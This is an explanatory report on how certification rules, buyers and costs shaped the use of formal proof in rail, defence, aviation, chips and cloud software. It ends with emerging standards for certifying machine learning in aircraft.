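Of the aircraft makers and suppliers that have published results, only Airbus appears to have made this kind of proof routine. Dassault described its work as experimental. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes many trials by Rockwell Collins over two decades, on microprocessors, flight control modes and cockpit displays. The company also used model checking to validate requirements, according to *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012). That can find mistakes early, but it does not necessarily replace any certification tests.

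Airbus has made some progress since 2017, when Moy found no acknowledged use of DO-333. By 2019 the authority had accepted the development and verification plans for Airbus's new process, in which CompCert supports compliance with DO-333, though this step comes well before approval of the finished software. Airbus intended to use the process to redesign the flight warning computer for its single-aisle jets and a computer for the regional aircraft maker ATR. Airbus's rule does not cover equipment it buys from suppliers.

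There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. AdaCore released a new version of its certification guidance, *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software* (Pothon, 2025), in September 2025, so at least one vendor still thinks the market is worth supporting. The release does not show that customers have certified proved software. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi's (2025) cautious assessment gives no reason to think aviation has changed much.

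Several obstacles have little to do with the standard. One is that companies have to adopt the method early in a project. Chapman describes a team that wrote a control system in ordinary Ada, planning to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke SPARK's rules, late changes badly slowed the project, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements. Even at Airbus, some developers wrote the code before the contract, and some designs needed more rework than expected because the higher-level requirements were still informal.

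Wiels and colleagues say that a good notation and an efficient tool are necessary but "absolutely not sufficient", because engineers also need to know which requirements to formalise and how to verify them. When Onera, the French aerospace laboratory where Wiels worked, helped develop a method for model checking, engineers spent a lot of time trying to understand the counterexamples, so the laboratory had to build another tool to explain them.

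Tool qualification is a cost that recurs with each project. Each qualification also covers only particular settings on a particular type of machine, so a new processor or operating system can mean repeating the work. Airbus automated the repeated work by having its process manager run the qualification tests whenever a project needs a combination of settings and machine that hasn't been qualified.

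## The British defence standard that made formal methods compulsory

RATP required the B method for one metro line. In 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence went much further and required formal methods for all safety-critical software in the equipment it bought. It set this requirement in Defence Standard 00-55 and dropped it 14 years later, although the best-documented project built to the standard had gone well.

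### From draft to interim standard

According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991), the standard took shape inside the ministry during the early 1980s. In April 1989, shortly before the draft came out, an MP asked whether it would make formal methods mandatory. A defence minister answered that consultation would settle how far it would require them (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1989).

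The May 1989 draft required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. Jones and Thomas (2020) write in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* that several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft. The ministry kept the requirement and published the document as an interim standard on 5 April 1991.

According to Chapman, the interim standard required suppliers to specify the system's behaviour formally and prove properties of both the specification and the code. They also had to analyse information flow, timing and memory use without running the program, and have a fully independent team verify the work.

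The Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991) covered only the development of software already designated as safety-critical. A companion, Defence Standard 00-56, dealt with hazard analysis and deciding which software was critical. *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, says that work on 00-56 began in early 1989 because 00-55 needed a context, and that it drew on the procedures of a large defence contractor.

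### Industry's objections and the replies

Suppliers argued that the required level of formality was unrealistic with existing technology. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004) describes the launch of the interim standard at a government laboratory in Malvern, where industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" but proposed no alternative. Amey attributed their objections to managers taking advice from their star programmers, who had the most to lose from a change of method. He worked for Praxis, which sold formal methods, and was writing more than a decade later.

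Some researchers who favoured formal methods also worried about cost. In *Formal Methods*, a University of York paper that cites the 1991 standard, Barroca and McDermid called the methods "both over-sold and under-used". They thought complete formal verification was so expensive that it could be justified only for systems whose failure would have very serious consequences, such as safety-critical ones. They expected large projects to use a "rigorous" style instead, in which engineers write out the main argument and skip the obvious steps. This would bring much of the benefit for much less money.

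Formally verifying software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station was expensive, but it is a poor guide to what 00-55 would have cost defence suppliers. The American company Westinghouse supplied the station's protection software, about 100,000 lines of code, without a formal specification, and the British nuclear regulator decided that the code needed formal verification. According to Jones and Thomas, the work ran from 1989 to 1993, cost £7 million and involved more than 80 people at its peak. A review by the operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to translating the specifications into a formal notation by hand. Defence suppliers working to 00-55 would have had a formal specification from the start.

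Chapman remembers sceptics asking whether proof needed a doctorate in mathematics. He answered that it needed only the skills expected of any qualified engineer on safety-critical work. The staffing of his own project suggests otherwise, since the four people who did the proofs were all experienced mathematicians and software engineers with several years in formal methods. One specialist company could find four such people, but a whole industry would have needed many more.

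The last objection was that defence suppliers would face one set of rules and civil suppliers another. When asked in Parliament why it was writing its own standard, the ministry replied that it preferred international standards but that no adequate one existed. The International Electrotechnical Commission started work on a civil standard after the ministry did, and Hansard records a promise to keep the two standards as close as possible.

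They later diverged on formal methods. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory at SIL 4 in IEC 61508, the civil standard that resulted.

### SHOLIS, a system built to the interim standard

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises a naval crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits for the type of helicopter and the manoeuvre, and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software as a subcontractor in a project that began in 1993. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) is the main account of the project, and three of its four authors worked for Praxis. King and colleagues believed SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 standards.

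Only 27,000 of the software's 133,000 lines are Ada declarations and statements. Another 74,000 are annotations that the SPARK tools read and the compiler ignores, and the rest are comments or blank.

Engineers wrote the specification in Z and produced about 150 proofs filling 500 pages, mostly about the specification and some about the design. Most of the proofs checked that an operation had a possible result in every situation where the system might use it. For example, if one rule required an alarm at wind speeds of 30 knots or more and another forbade it at 30 knots or less, no result would satisfy both rules at exactly 30 knots, and the proof would fail. Eleven of the faults the engineers found were contradictions, and seven were missing cases. The engineers wrote the proofs as rigorous arguments with limited help from tools, much as Barroca and McDermid had recommended.

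The code proofs were more mechanical. The SPARK tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations and proved three-quarters of them automatically. Around 5,900 of the obligations concerned run-time errors. The engineers checked the whole program for these, because a crash in a non-critical part could stop a critical one. They proved only the safety-critical code against its specification.

The project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded 330 faults. The table shows how many faults each kind of checking found per person-year, calculated from those two totals and the percentages in the slide *Fault Breakdown*.

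| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of total effort | Faults per person-year (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Z | 16% | 2.5% | 111 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 39 |
| Integration tests | 1.25% | 1% | 22 |
| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 20 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 14 |
| Unit tests | 15.75% | 25% | 11 |

The Z proofs and unit testing each found a little over 50 faults, but the proofs took a tenth of the effort. The four kinds of testing together found almost twice as many faults as the two kinds of proof, but took five times the effort.

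The order of work affects these rates. The Z proofs came first, when more faults remained, whereas much of the unit testing was complete before most of the code proof began. A better comparison comes from two groups who worked on the same specification over the same period with similar effort. The group writing proofs found 50 faults in it, while the group writing test cases from it found four. The development and verification teams had both already reviewed the document. King and colleagues think the provers did better because they had to understand the specification more deeply than any other reader.

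Code proof mostly revealed run-time errors that were unlikely to occur, but it also exposed a path through the program that broke one of the safety invariants. Once the developers understood this path, one of them went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons and put the system into a plainly invalid state.

Testing found problems that proof could not. The SPARK proofs could not deal precisely with rounding, and tests revealed faults in two small but critical calculations. Validation tests often caught requirements that were wrong or that the engineers had mistranslated into Z. Amey adds that some late problems involved requirements outside the formal model, such as the need for the system to keep working while somebody removed and replaced its circuit boards.

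SHOLIS shows that a skilled team could meet the standard, and that proof took only 7% of the effort. It doesn't show that the standard saved money, because nobody built the same system without proof, and King and colleagues did not compare how serious the faults were. Praxis's independent verification team checked the proofs and the customer inspected none of them, which suggests that the ministry was asking for a kind of evidence it was not well placed to judge.

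### The 1997 issue, obsolescence and return

A full version, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), replaced the interim standard on 1 August 1997. It kept the requirement for formal methods and included several examples from SHOLIS. "Safety related" replaced "safety critical" in the title.

The ministry changed its approach in the third issue of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) describes this as a move away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers now had to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014).

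A supplier could still submit a proof as part of a safety case but did not have to. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, explains how to treat missing evidence under the next issue of the standard, from 2007. A supplier could leave a gap if closing it would cost far more than the benefit was worth. This meant a supplier could omit a proof because it was too expensive, if the ministry accepted that argument.

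The new freedom caused problems because the standard set out what suppliers had to show but not how, and Menon and colleagues report that project teams felt the lack of guidance. On the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, the ministry's team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The ministry commissioned guidance, whose first version appeared in August 2009, but Jolliffe wrote in 2014 that a satisfactory answer had proved "elusive". Meanwhile, people kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, which remained one of the most popular defence standards.

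The ministry therefore decided to reissue the standard under its old number. A notice for a 2014 seminar, Parsons's *SCSC Event*, describes the ministry as "resurrecting" the standard with a new title that covered "programmable elements", a broader term than software. Jones and Thomas say that this third issue recommended civil standards such as DO-178 and IEC 61508, so it did not restore the requirement to use formal methods.

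### Why the ministry dropped the requirement

A change of policy is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Hamilton described the shift from processes to arguments at the time, and 00-55 became obsolete about four months after the date on the new 00-56. Hamilton also says that the new approach gave more flexibility with off-the-shelf components. Rules about how to develop software, like those in 00-55, are hard to apply to these components because they have already been developed. The ministry's original reason for writing its own standard, the lack of an adequate international one in 1989, had also weakened because IEC 61508 was available by 2005.

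In *Software Safety Assessment*, a mailing-list post sent from a ministry address, Inge (2015) says that an organisation may declare a standard obsolete because it no longer wants to do business that way, even though its techniques may still be sound. Inge was not writing about 00-55 in particular, but the point fits this history.

Another explanation, that the ministry required a method before it was ready, accounts for the hostility in 1989 and 1991 better than for the withdrawal. The ministry renewed the requirement in 1997, after six years of experience, and dropped it only when the tools were better and computers far faster. Chapman estimated in 2000 that computing power had grown about a hundredfold since the SHOLIS work of 1996 and 1997. The method's immaturity may well have limited how many projects complied, since King and colleagues still believed in 2000 that theirs was the first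 to finish.

The evidence that suppliers easily obtained waivers is weak. Jones and Thomas write that the ministry made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, which suggests that it decided project by project whether to require it. In 1989 the minister had also left open how far the standard would apply to individual contracts. Selective use would have weakened the demand for proof, but the ministry does not seem to have published how often it excused suppliers from the standard.

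There is also little evidence that the ministry was too small a buyer. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, called the sector the standard governed "large, influential". A large buyer can dictate how a company develops a system made only for that buyer, such as SHOLIS. It has less power over a product designed mainly for other customers, and the ministry's interest in off-the-shelf components suggests that this limit may have mattered.

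### The top grades of security evaluation

Security evaluation schemes also required formal methods, but only at their highest grades, such as A1 in the American "Orange Book" of the 1980s, E6 in the European ITSEC scheme and EAL7 in the international Common Criteria. Few products reached these grades. A vendor could do less work and still get a certificate at a lower grade, but a supplier whose contract imposed 00-55 had no such choice.

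One system that Praxis built to E6 was the certification authority for a smart-card scheme called MULTOS. The authority issues the digital certificates that stop people from forging cards and applications. Amey reports productivity of 28 lines of code per person per day, counting all the work from requirements to testing, which he considered high for such a critical system. The system had 0.04 defects per thousand lines. Praxis also offered to correct any departure from the formal specification at its own expense. It could do so because Praxis and its customer had agreed on exactly what the system should do.

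Chapman, whose company sold SPARK, thought SPARK was "almost certainly" the only industrial-strength language that met the E6 requirement for unambiguous definitions. If he was right, most software companies would have had to switch programming languages before they could attempt the top grade.

Good results did not always bring more orders. The US National Security Agency asked Praxis to show that formal methods were practical by building Tokeneer, an experimental system for controlling access to a secure area. The agency could find no faults in the software and told Praxis that its productivity was the highest the agency had ever seen. Yet Jones and Thomas say that the project did not lead to sales of the SPARK tools or to further projects for the agency.

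Some buyers also feared that strong evidence would raise the standard for later projects. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, about using SPARK and proofs for a new system called iFACTS. Someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator such strong evidence, the regulator might always demand it. NATS went ahead, and Praxis's successor, Altran UK, delivered iFACTS using Z and SPARK.

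## How far certification caused the demand

The objector at NATS feared that a regulator, once it had seen proofs, would always insist on them. Regulators in aviation and rail have seldom done so. Most companies that adopted proof started before the standards gave it much weight, and later standards did not require them to continue. Certification may still have created the demand less directly, by making buyers more exacting or by making testing so expensive that proof became cheaper.

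### Standards, buyers and costs

The table gives the main cases in date order, with the rule on proof that applied when each began.

| Start | Use of proof | Rule on proof at the time | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | SACEM | No railway software standard | The builder's engineers, later RATP |
| 1989 | Sizewell B | A decision about this station only | The nuclear regulator |
| 1993 | SHOLIS | Compulsory under Defence Standard 00-55 | The Ministry of Defence |
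| 1995 | Line 14 | EN 50128 not yet published | RATP |
| 2002 | Airbus unit proof | Possible as an "alternative method" | Airbus |
| 2004 | Dassault's robustness analysis | Possible as an "alternative method" | Dassault |
| 2010 | PERF | "Highly recommended", with testing accepted | RATP |

SHOLIS is the only case in which a written standard compelled a supplier to use proof. Early rail projects influenced the standard before it could influence suppliers, since EN 50128 drew on SACEM and Line 14. The years after 2001 are a fairer test of the standard's influence, because the "highly recommended" rating then applied to every supplier of SIL 4 software. Siemens, which already had the B method, was the only supplier to use it on the four Paris lines that RATP re-equipped. In aviation, DO-333 removed a barrier in 2011, but five years later no avionics project had acknowledged using it.

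Certification rules may not have been the main obstacle to adopting formal methods. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* reports the views of 31 people in American aerospace, at organisations including Boeing, NASA and the FAA. Their top three kinds of barrier were education, tools and the industrial environment, which covered things such as contracts and schedules. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that a standard more open to formal methods would leave the larger problems in place. A standard that required formal methods might have had more effect. Large European companies repeatedly fought to keep them optional in IEC 61508, presumably because they expected a mandatory rating to change what they had to do.

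Pressure from a powerful buyer explains the timing better. RATP paid for the B tools and then required B in a contract, and the Ministry of Defence did much the same with formal methods in general. When procurement rules stopped RATP from requiring B, suppliers that lacked the method did not adopt it, as one would expect if the contract requirement had been the cause. But GEC Alsthom's engineers were already proving SACEM's code while RATP was sceptical, and accounts of unit proof at Airbus do not mention any airline asking for it. RATP also helped certify its own trains, so it made its demands partly as a safety authority.

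Cost best explains Airbus's use of formal methods, since the company wanted to replace expensive unit tests. It also helps explain why Siemens and Alstom kept using B after RATP could no longer require it. It cannot explain SACEM, where proof saved no testing. In rail, the most likely sequence is that engineers came to distrust testing, then a buyer paid for the first usable tools, and savings on later projects kept the method in use.

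Those savings still depend on certification. Aviation projects spend so much on verification largely to satisfy an authority. If Airbus had been free to test less, proof would have saved it less money. Certification therefore created a demand for evidence, and proof has to compete with testing to supply it.

### When proof costs less than testing

A company that expects to release a product *r* times can compare the total cost of each method. Testing costs T0 to set up and *t* for each release, while proof costs P0 to set up and *p* for each release:

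```
Testing:  T0 + r·t
Proof:    P0 + r·p
```

Proof usually costs more to set up, because engineers have to learn the tools and write a formal specification. It can cost less per release, because they can rerun most of the proofs automatically. In that case the total costs are equal at *r* = (P0 − T0)/(*t* − *p*) releases, and proof is cheaper for any larger number.

Dassault needed about a person-month to set up its analysis and then saved about a person-month on each release. It would therefore break even after one release, which matches Moy and Ledinot's statement that a single release brings no economic gain. Ten releases would save about nine person-months, or about five if the algorithms changed so much that every second release needed a full new set-up. Dassault replaced manual analysis, so its figures are weak evidence about the cost of testing.

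RATP's first use of PERF cost about as much as conventional validation, so its break-even point was also one release. Overall, RATP put the reduction in validation workload at roughly 25%. Bonvoisin does not say how many releases that average covers. If each conventional validation cost the same, a 25% saving over two releases would mean that the second proof cost half as much as conventional validation. Over ten releases, each later proof would have cost about 72% as much. Bonvoisin writes that the cost of proof "falls sharply" when engineers check changes, which fits two releases better than ten.

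This assumes that proof earns certification credit. Without credit, the developer has to do proof on top of all the testing, and savings in verification alone can never make up for the extra work. Partial credit can help little or not at all. In an invented example, testing takes 2 person-months to set up and 10 per release, while proof takes 12 and 4. With full credit, proof takes less total work from the second release on. If the authority lets the developer drop only half the testing, proof doesn't save work until the twelfth release, and at 40% or less it never does. In general, proof can save work only if the share of testing it replaces is greater than the work proof takes per release divided by the work testing takes per release.

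The model also assumes that costs stay constant and that one company both invests and receives the savings. Neither assumption held on Line 14, where RATP paid for much of the tool and Matra saved on testing. Airbus paid something like a second set-up cost when its original prover became obsolete. Reuse, by contrast, lowers the set-up cost per system. Alstom's train control product, developed with B, runs on about 100 metro lines, so Alstom can spread that cost far more widely than a company building a single system.

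Most experts in formal methods expect a delayed return, as the model would predict. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a survey of 130 experts in which 58.5% thought formal methods profitable in the medium and long term, 12.3% in the long term only, and 15% immediately. The respondents had made careers in the subject, so managers deciding whether to pay for it may well be less hopeful. Ter Beek and colleagues add that managers judge formal methods too risky because the benefits are unclear.

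The model's largest omission is the cost of a fault that reaches customers. In industries with no safety regulator, that cost has sometimes been enough to create demand for proof.

### Intel after the division bug

In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel said an error in a script had left five entries out of the chip's lookup table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry, traces the fault to a mathematical mistake that removed 16 entries, five of which could trigger the bug. Intel considered the problem extremely minor but agreed to replace the chips after weeks of bad publicity. Its 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off processors.

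More testing might not have helped. *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods* (Harrison, 2003) reports that the faulty divider had successfully run billions of test cases and real applications. An arithmetic unit that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs. Designs were also becoming more complicated, and Harrison, who worked on proof at Intel, reported that the number of bugs quadrupled with each generation. Engineers introduced about 8,000 bugs while designing the Pentium 4, though they caught nearly all of them before manufacture.

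Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic circuits to the division bug. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive formal verification of execution engines, the parts that carry out calculations, as standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects over two decades.

For most of that time, Intel used proof in addition to testing. But *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how the Core i7 team made proof the main check on the execution cluster, which implements more than 2,700 basic operations, and stopped coverage-driven testing of it. Engineers still ran simpler simulations early in the design and tested the chip as a whole.

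The work took about 20 person-years. The team was about the size of a normal testing team for such a cluster, perhaps slightly larger. Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any cluster in the design. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Incorrect specifications caused three of the five misses, and the other two occurred because engineers had not finished the relevant proofs in time.

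Testing a chip before manufacture is slow because a computer has to simulate its circuits. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles per second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion, so a single simulation would have needed between about 28 and 42 years to cover one second of the chip's operation.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof had looked like a poor investment. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit, so proof finds only a few rare ones at considerable expense. Combining the two methods within one part of a design saves little, because testers still have to exercise the proved functions to gain confidence in everything around them. The subgroup that wrote DO-333 reached a similar conclusion about mixing the two within a component. But Intel could drop the tests on its own authority, whereas an aircraft maker has to persuade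 a regulator first.

The 1994 charge also shows how failure can cost more than verification. Cutting the chance of another such loss by one percentage point would be worth $4.75 million on average. At an assumed $250,000 per engineer-year, the Core i7 effort would have cost $5 million, before subtracting the cost of the tests it replaced.

### IBM and Amazon

Even a commercially successful formal method can fall out of use if nobody outside the company requires it. From the early 1980s until 1993, IBM worked with Oxford University to apply the Z notation to CICS, transaction-processing software used by banks and retailers. Engineers found more problems early and fewer overall, and the partners won a Queen's Award in 1992. Jones and Thomas report that participants at a 2011 reunion found little trace of Z still in use at the IBM laboratory. Some supporters had moved to other jobs, and less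 sympathetic managers had taken over decisions about methods.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has kept using formal methods for longer. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that AWS engineers began using formal specification and model checking in 2011. They did so because they found testing code inadequate for finding subtle design errors, a reason AWS (2023) repeats in a presentation. Such an error might appear only when several computers fail or exchange messages in an unusual order.

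AWS had a second reason to use formal methods, which was to make its software faster. Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that being able to check a proposed optimisation makes cautious engineers bolder. By modelling a database protocol, engineers found that it could commit a transaction in 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Engineers also proved the correctness of changes that raised an encryption routine's throughput by up to 94% on one processor. Faster software reduces AWS's computing bill, so the company can profit from these proofs even if customers never ask for them.

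Brooker and Desai consider full proof worth its "significant investment" for critical security boundaries, such as the one between customers who share a machine. AWS has since proved the correctness of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which enforces that boundary. The models and proofs run to 330,000 lines, according to Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. The engine is part of AWS's Graviton5 servers, which are generally available (InfoQ, June 2026).

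AWS still tests the engine to a high standard and describes proof and testing as complementary, so the proof did not replace its tests. It offers the proof to customers as extra assurance, but there is little evidence yet of how much they value it. The customers InfoQ mentions, including Honeycomb and Airbnb, praise the servers' speed.

Intel and AWS had strong reasons to pay for proofs without a regulator requiring them, because each would bear much of the cost of a serious fault and could spread the cost of the proofs over a huge volume of sales. Train and aircraft suppliers also lose money after an accident, but passengers suffer the worst of the harm. A supplier that considered only its own losses would spend too little on assurance, which is one reason to have certification.

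### What clean safety records can show

RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM after 26 years. Assuming 20 hours of service a day, that is about 190,000 hours. The rule used for failure-free tests then gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Counting the equipment on, say, fifty trains separately would lower the limit to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, still some 300 times the target of 10⁻⁹. The record therefore can't show whether the software meets the target or is much worse.

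Accident records also can't show whether proof is safer than testing, because both methods have produced almost no accidents. Under DO-178B, nearly all airborne software relied on tests, and its coding faults caused no known deaths.

The benefit of certification is also hard to measure, because every airliner in service has passed it and there is no comparable uncertified fleet. Accident rates have fallen over the decades, but engines, pilot training and air traffic control have improved over the same period.

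Faults found before service are more informative. RATP found unsafe bugs every time it used PERF, so the suppliers' validation had missed some despite following a demanding standard. This supports a second, independent check, but does not show that the check must be a proof. On SHOLIS, people writing proofs found far more faults in a specification than people writing test cases from it, but the comparison involved few people and only one document.

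Jones and Thomas describe two other attempts at comparison, neither of which could measure accidents. In one, two researchers studied the code and records of CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers that Praxis had specified formally. They concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code. In the other, published in 1996, developers specified the same secure component both formally and informally, and the results favoured doing formal work early.

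No controlled comparison shows that proved software causes fewer accidents than software certified through testing. Intel's count of bugs by cluster comes closest to a comparison of finished products, but engineers had chosen the execution cluster because it suited proof, and they had years of earlier proofs to reuse.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft, which the FAA had certified in 2017, had a new function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

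The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, which was to act on data from one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and to act again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so it rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic. Under the single-failure rule, a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

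The FAA also failed in its oversight. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and some FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become during development. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the causes of the crashes included faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

Unit proof would not have prevented the crashes, because the code could have passed a proof against those requirements. Moy and Ledinot had observed in 2013 that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. A proof about the whole aircraft, like the Event-B work on the New York subway, might have helped by forcing engineers to write down their assumptions about the sensor and the pilots. Someone with the authority to stop the project would still have had to question those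 assumptions.

### Five conditions for a market in proof

Formal proof became established where most of five conditions were present, and many of the projects that disappointed lacked at least one. The evidence comes from a small set of projects, mostly described by people who worked on them, so the five conditions are only a reasonable interpretation of the record.

A requirement creates demand for formal methods only if sellers cannot avoid it. RATP's contract for Line 14 met this condition because no bidder could supply the train protection without using the B method. Vendors could avoid the top grades of security evaluation, since they could still sell a product with a lower grade. Intel faced no such requirement, but its fear of another recall had a similar effect.

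Buyer and seller also need to agree on a specification. Praxis wrote a formal one for CDIS while still bidding, and sent NATS more than 100 requests for clarification. It then felt able to promise to repair major faults for free for five years, on a contract worth more than its annual turnover. At Sizewell B, the formal specification was written after the software, which made verification expensive. An agreed specification can still be wrong, as happened with the 737 MAX.

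The proof has to be feasible within the project's schedule. Intel's engineers relied on "recipes", strategies that had already worked on similar circuits. They warned that without a recipe, verifiers may have to solve a research problem before they can estimate how long the job will take. Early attempts to model-check railway interlockings had this difficulty and succeeded only on small layouts.

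A seller can recover the cost of formal proof only if the certifier accepts it in place of some tests. Matra dropped unit tests on Line 14 and roughly broke even. SACEM's builders saved nothing because they had to test the same software they had proved.

Finally, the buyer or authority must be able to judge what it receives. RATP had engineers who could build their own models and challenge a supplier's work. The Ministry of Defence required proof but inspected none of the proofs on SHOLIS. When the customer doesn't inspect proofs, a supplier has less reason to make them meaningful, since a weak proof may satisfy the customer just as well.

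Civil aviation has come close to meeting the last four conditions since 2011, at least for well-understood control software. But no stage of certification requires proof, and there is little published evidence of routine use of formal methods outside Airbus.

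## How aviation and rail are certifying machine learning

Engineers write ordinary control software from requirements. In machine learning, a training program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until a model gives the right outputs for a set of examples. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a simple function to the total. Aviation companies want neural networks for tasks that are hard to specify in detail, such as finding a runway in a camera image, but certification under DO-178C depends on being able to write those details down.

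### Why a trained network does not fit DO-178C

The program that runs a simple network can be very short:

```
for each layer
  for each unit in the layer
    sum := bias + total of (weight × input)
    output := max(0, sum)
```

An engineer following DO-178C has to trace every part of a program back to a requirement. The code that runs a neural network is easy to trace, but the same code could run a network that recognises runways or one that recommends altitudes. The two networks differ in their weights, which are numbers set in training, and no requirement calls for any particular weight. Changing one weight may shift many outputs slightly, so an engineer cannot say what that weight is for.

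Structural coverage also stops being useful. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the units to some degree. A test with one clear picture of a runway would run every statement in the program without showing how the network behaves in fog.

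The kind of unit proof Airbus uses has the same weakness. It could show that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but a well-trained network and a useless one would both pass. A proof about the network's behaviour has to account for the weights.

A network's outputs could also change when engineers convert it to run on a small avionics computer, whose arithmetic can differ slightly from that of the powerful computers used to train it.

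### ED-324, a standard still in draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing aerospace standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the report concluded that traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. The committee has since been writing a new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

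*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, describes the limits of the first issue. It covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers. The model must be non-adaptive, meaning it does not keep learning in service. Its function can be no more critical than DAL C, or the equivalent level for air traffic systems. Security and human factors are out of scope.

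The draft adds a stage of development between the system requirements and DO-178C:

1. Engineers define what the learned component must do and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. They collect data and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and check that it meets its requirements.
4. They build it into software or hardware for the aircraft, following DO-178C or its hardware counterpart, and check that it still performs as it did after training.

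Engineers usually draw design and verification as a V. This process has two rounds of each, so they call it W-shaped.

The committee calls its approach performance-based because it regards safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This suggests that most of the evidence will be statistical. A developer who shows that a model stays within its permitted error rate on representative data would have little need for a proof.

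The committee says the DAL C limit is meant to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its members have not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. Another reason to stop at C is the amount of testing that higher levels would require. By the 95% rule for failure-free tests, demonstrating level C's tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour takes 300,000 hours, which a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would log in one year. The same fleet would need ten thousand years for level A. For ordinary software, authorities rely on reviews and traceability instead, but both are less effective for neural networks.

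The first SAE ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. Publication has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, but by August the committee's target was June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December, with a meeting planned for 7 December. The target for worked use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

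### What EASA asks for

EASA is writing its own rules at the same time. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worried ED-324 would arrive too late to support those rules. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them under their oversight (Level 2).

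In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects from developers. A developer must state the system's purpose and operating limits, and show that the data represent the conditions within those limits. The developer must also verify that the model performs well enough, withstands disturbances and works on new inputs, and provide evidence on explanations for users, the human's role and monitoring in service. EASA told Halldale's training magazine *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and does not permit learning during operation.

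EASA's earlier guidance, a concept paper, gives more detail on verification. One objective calls for a "quantifiable generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Applicants can support the bound with extensive tests and mathematical analysis. EASA also said it would initially accept only applications whose learned parts were below levels A and B, the same ceiling as in ED-324.

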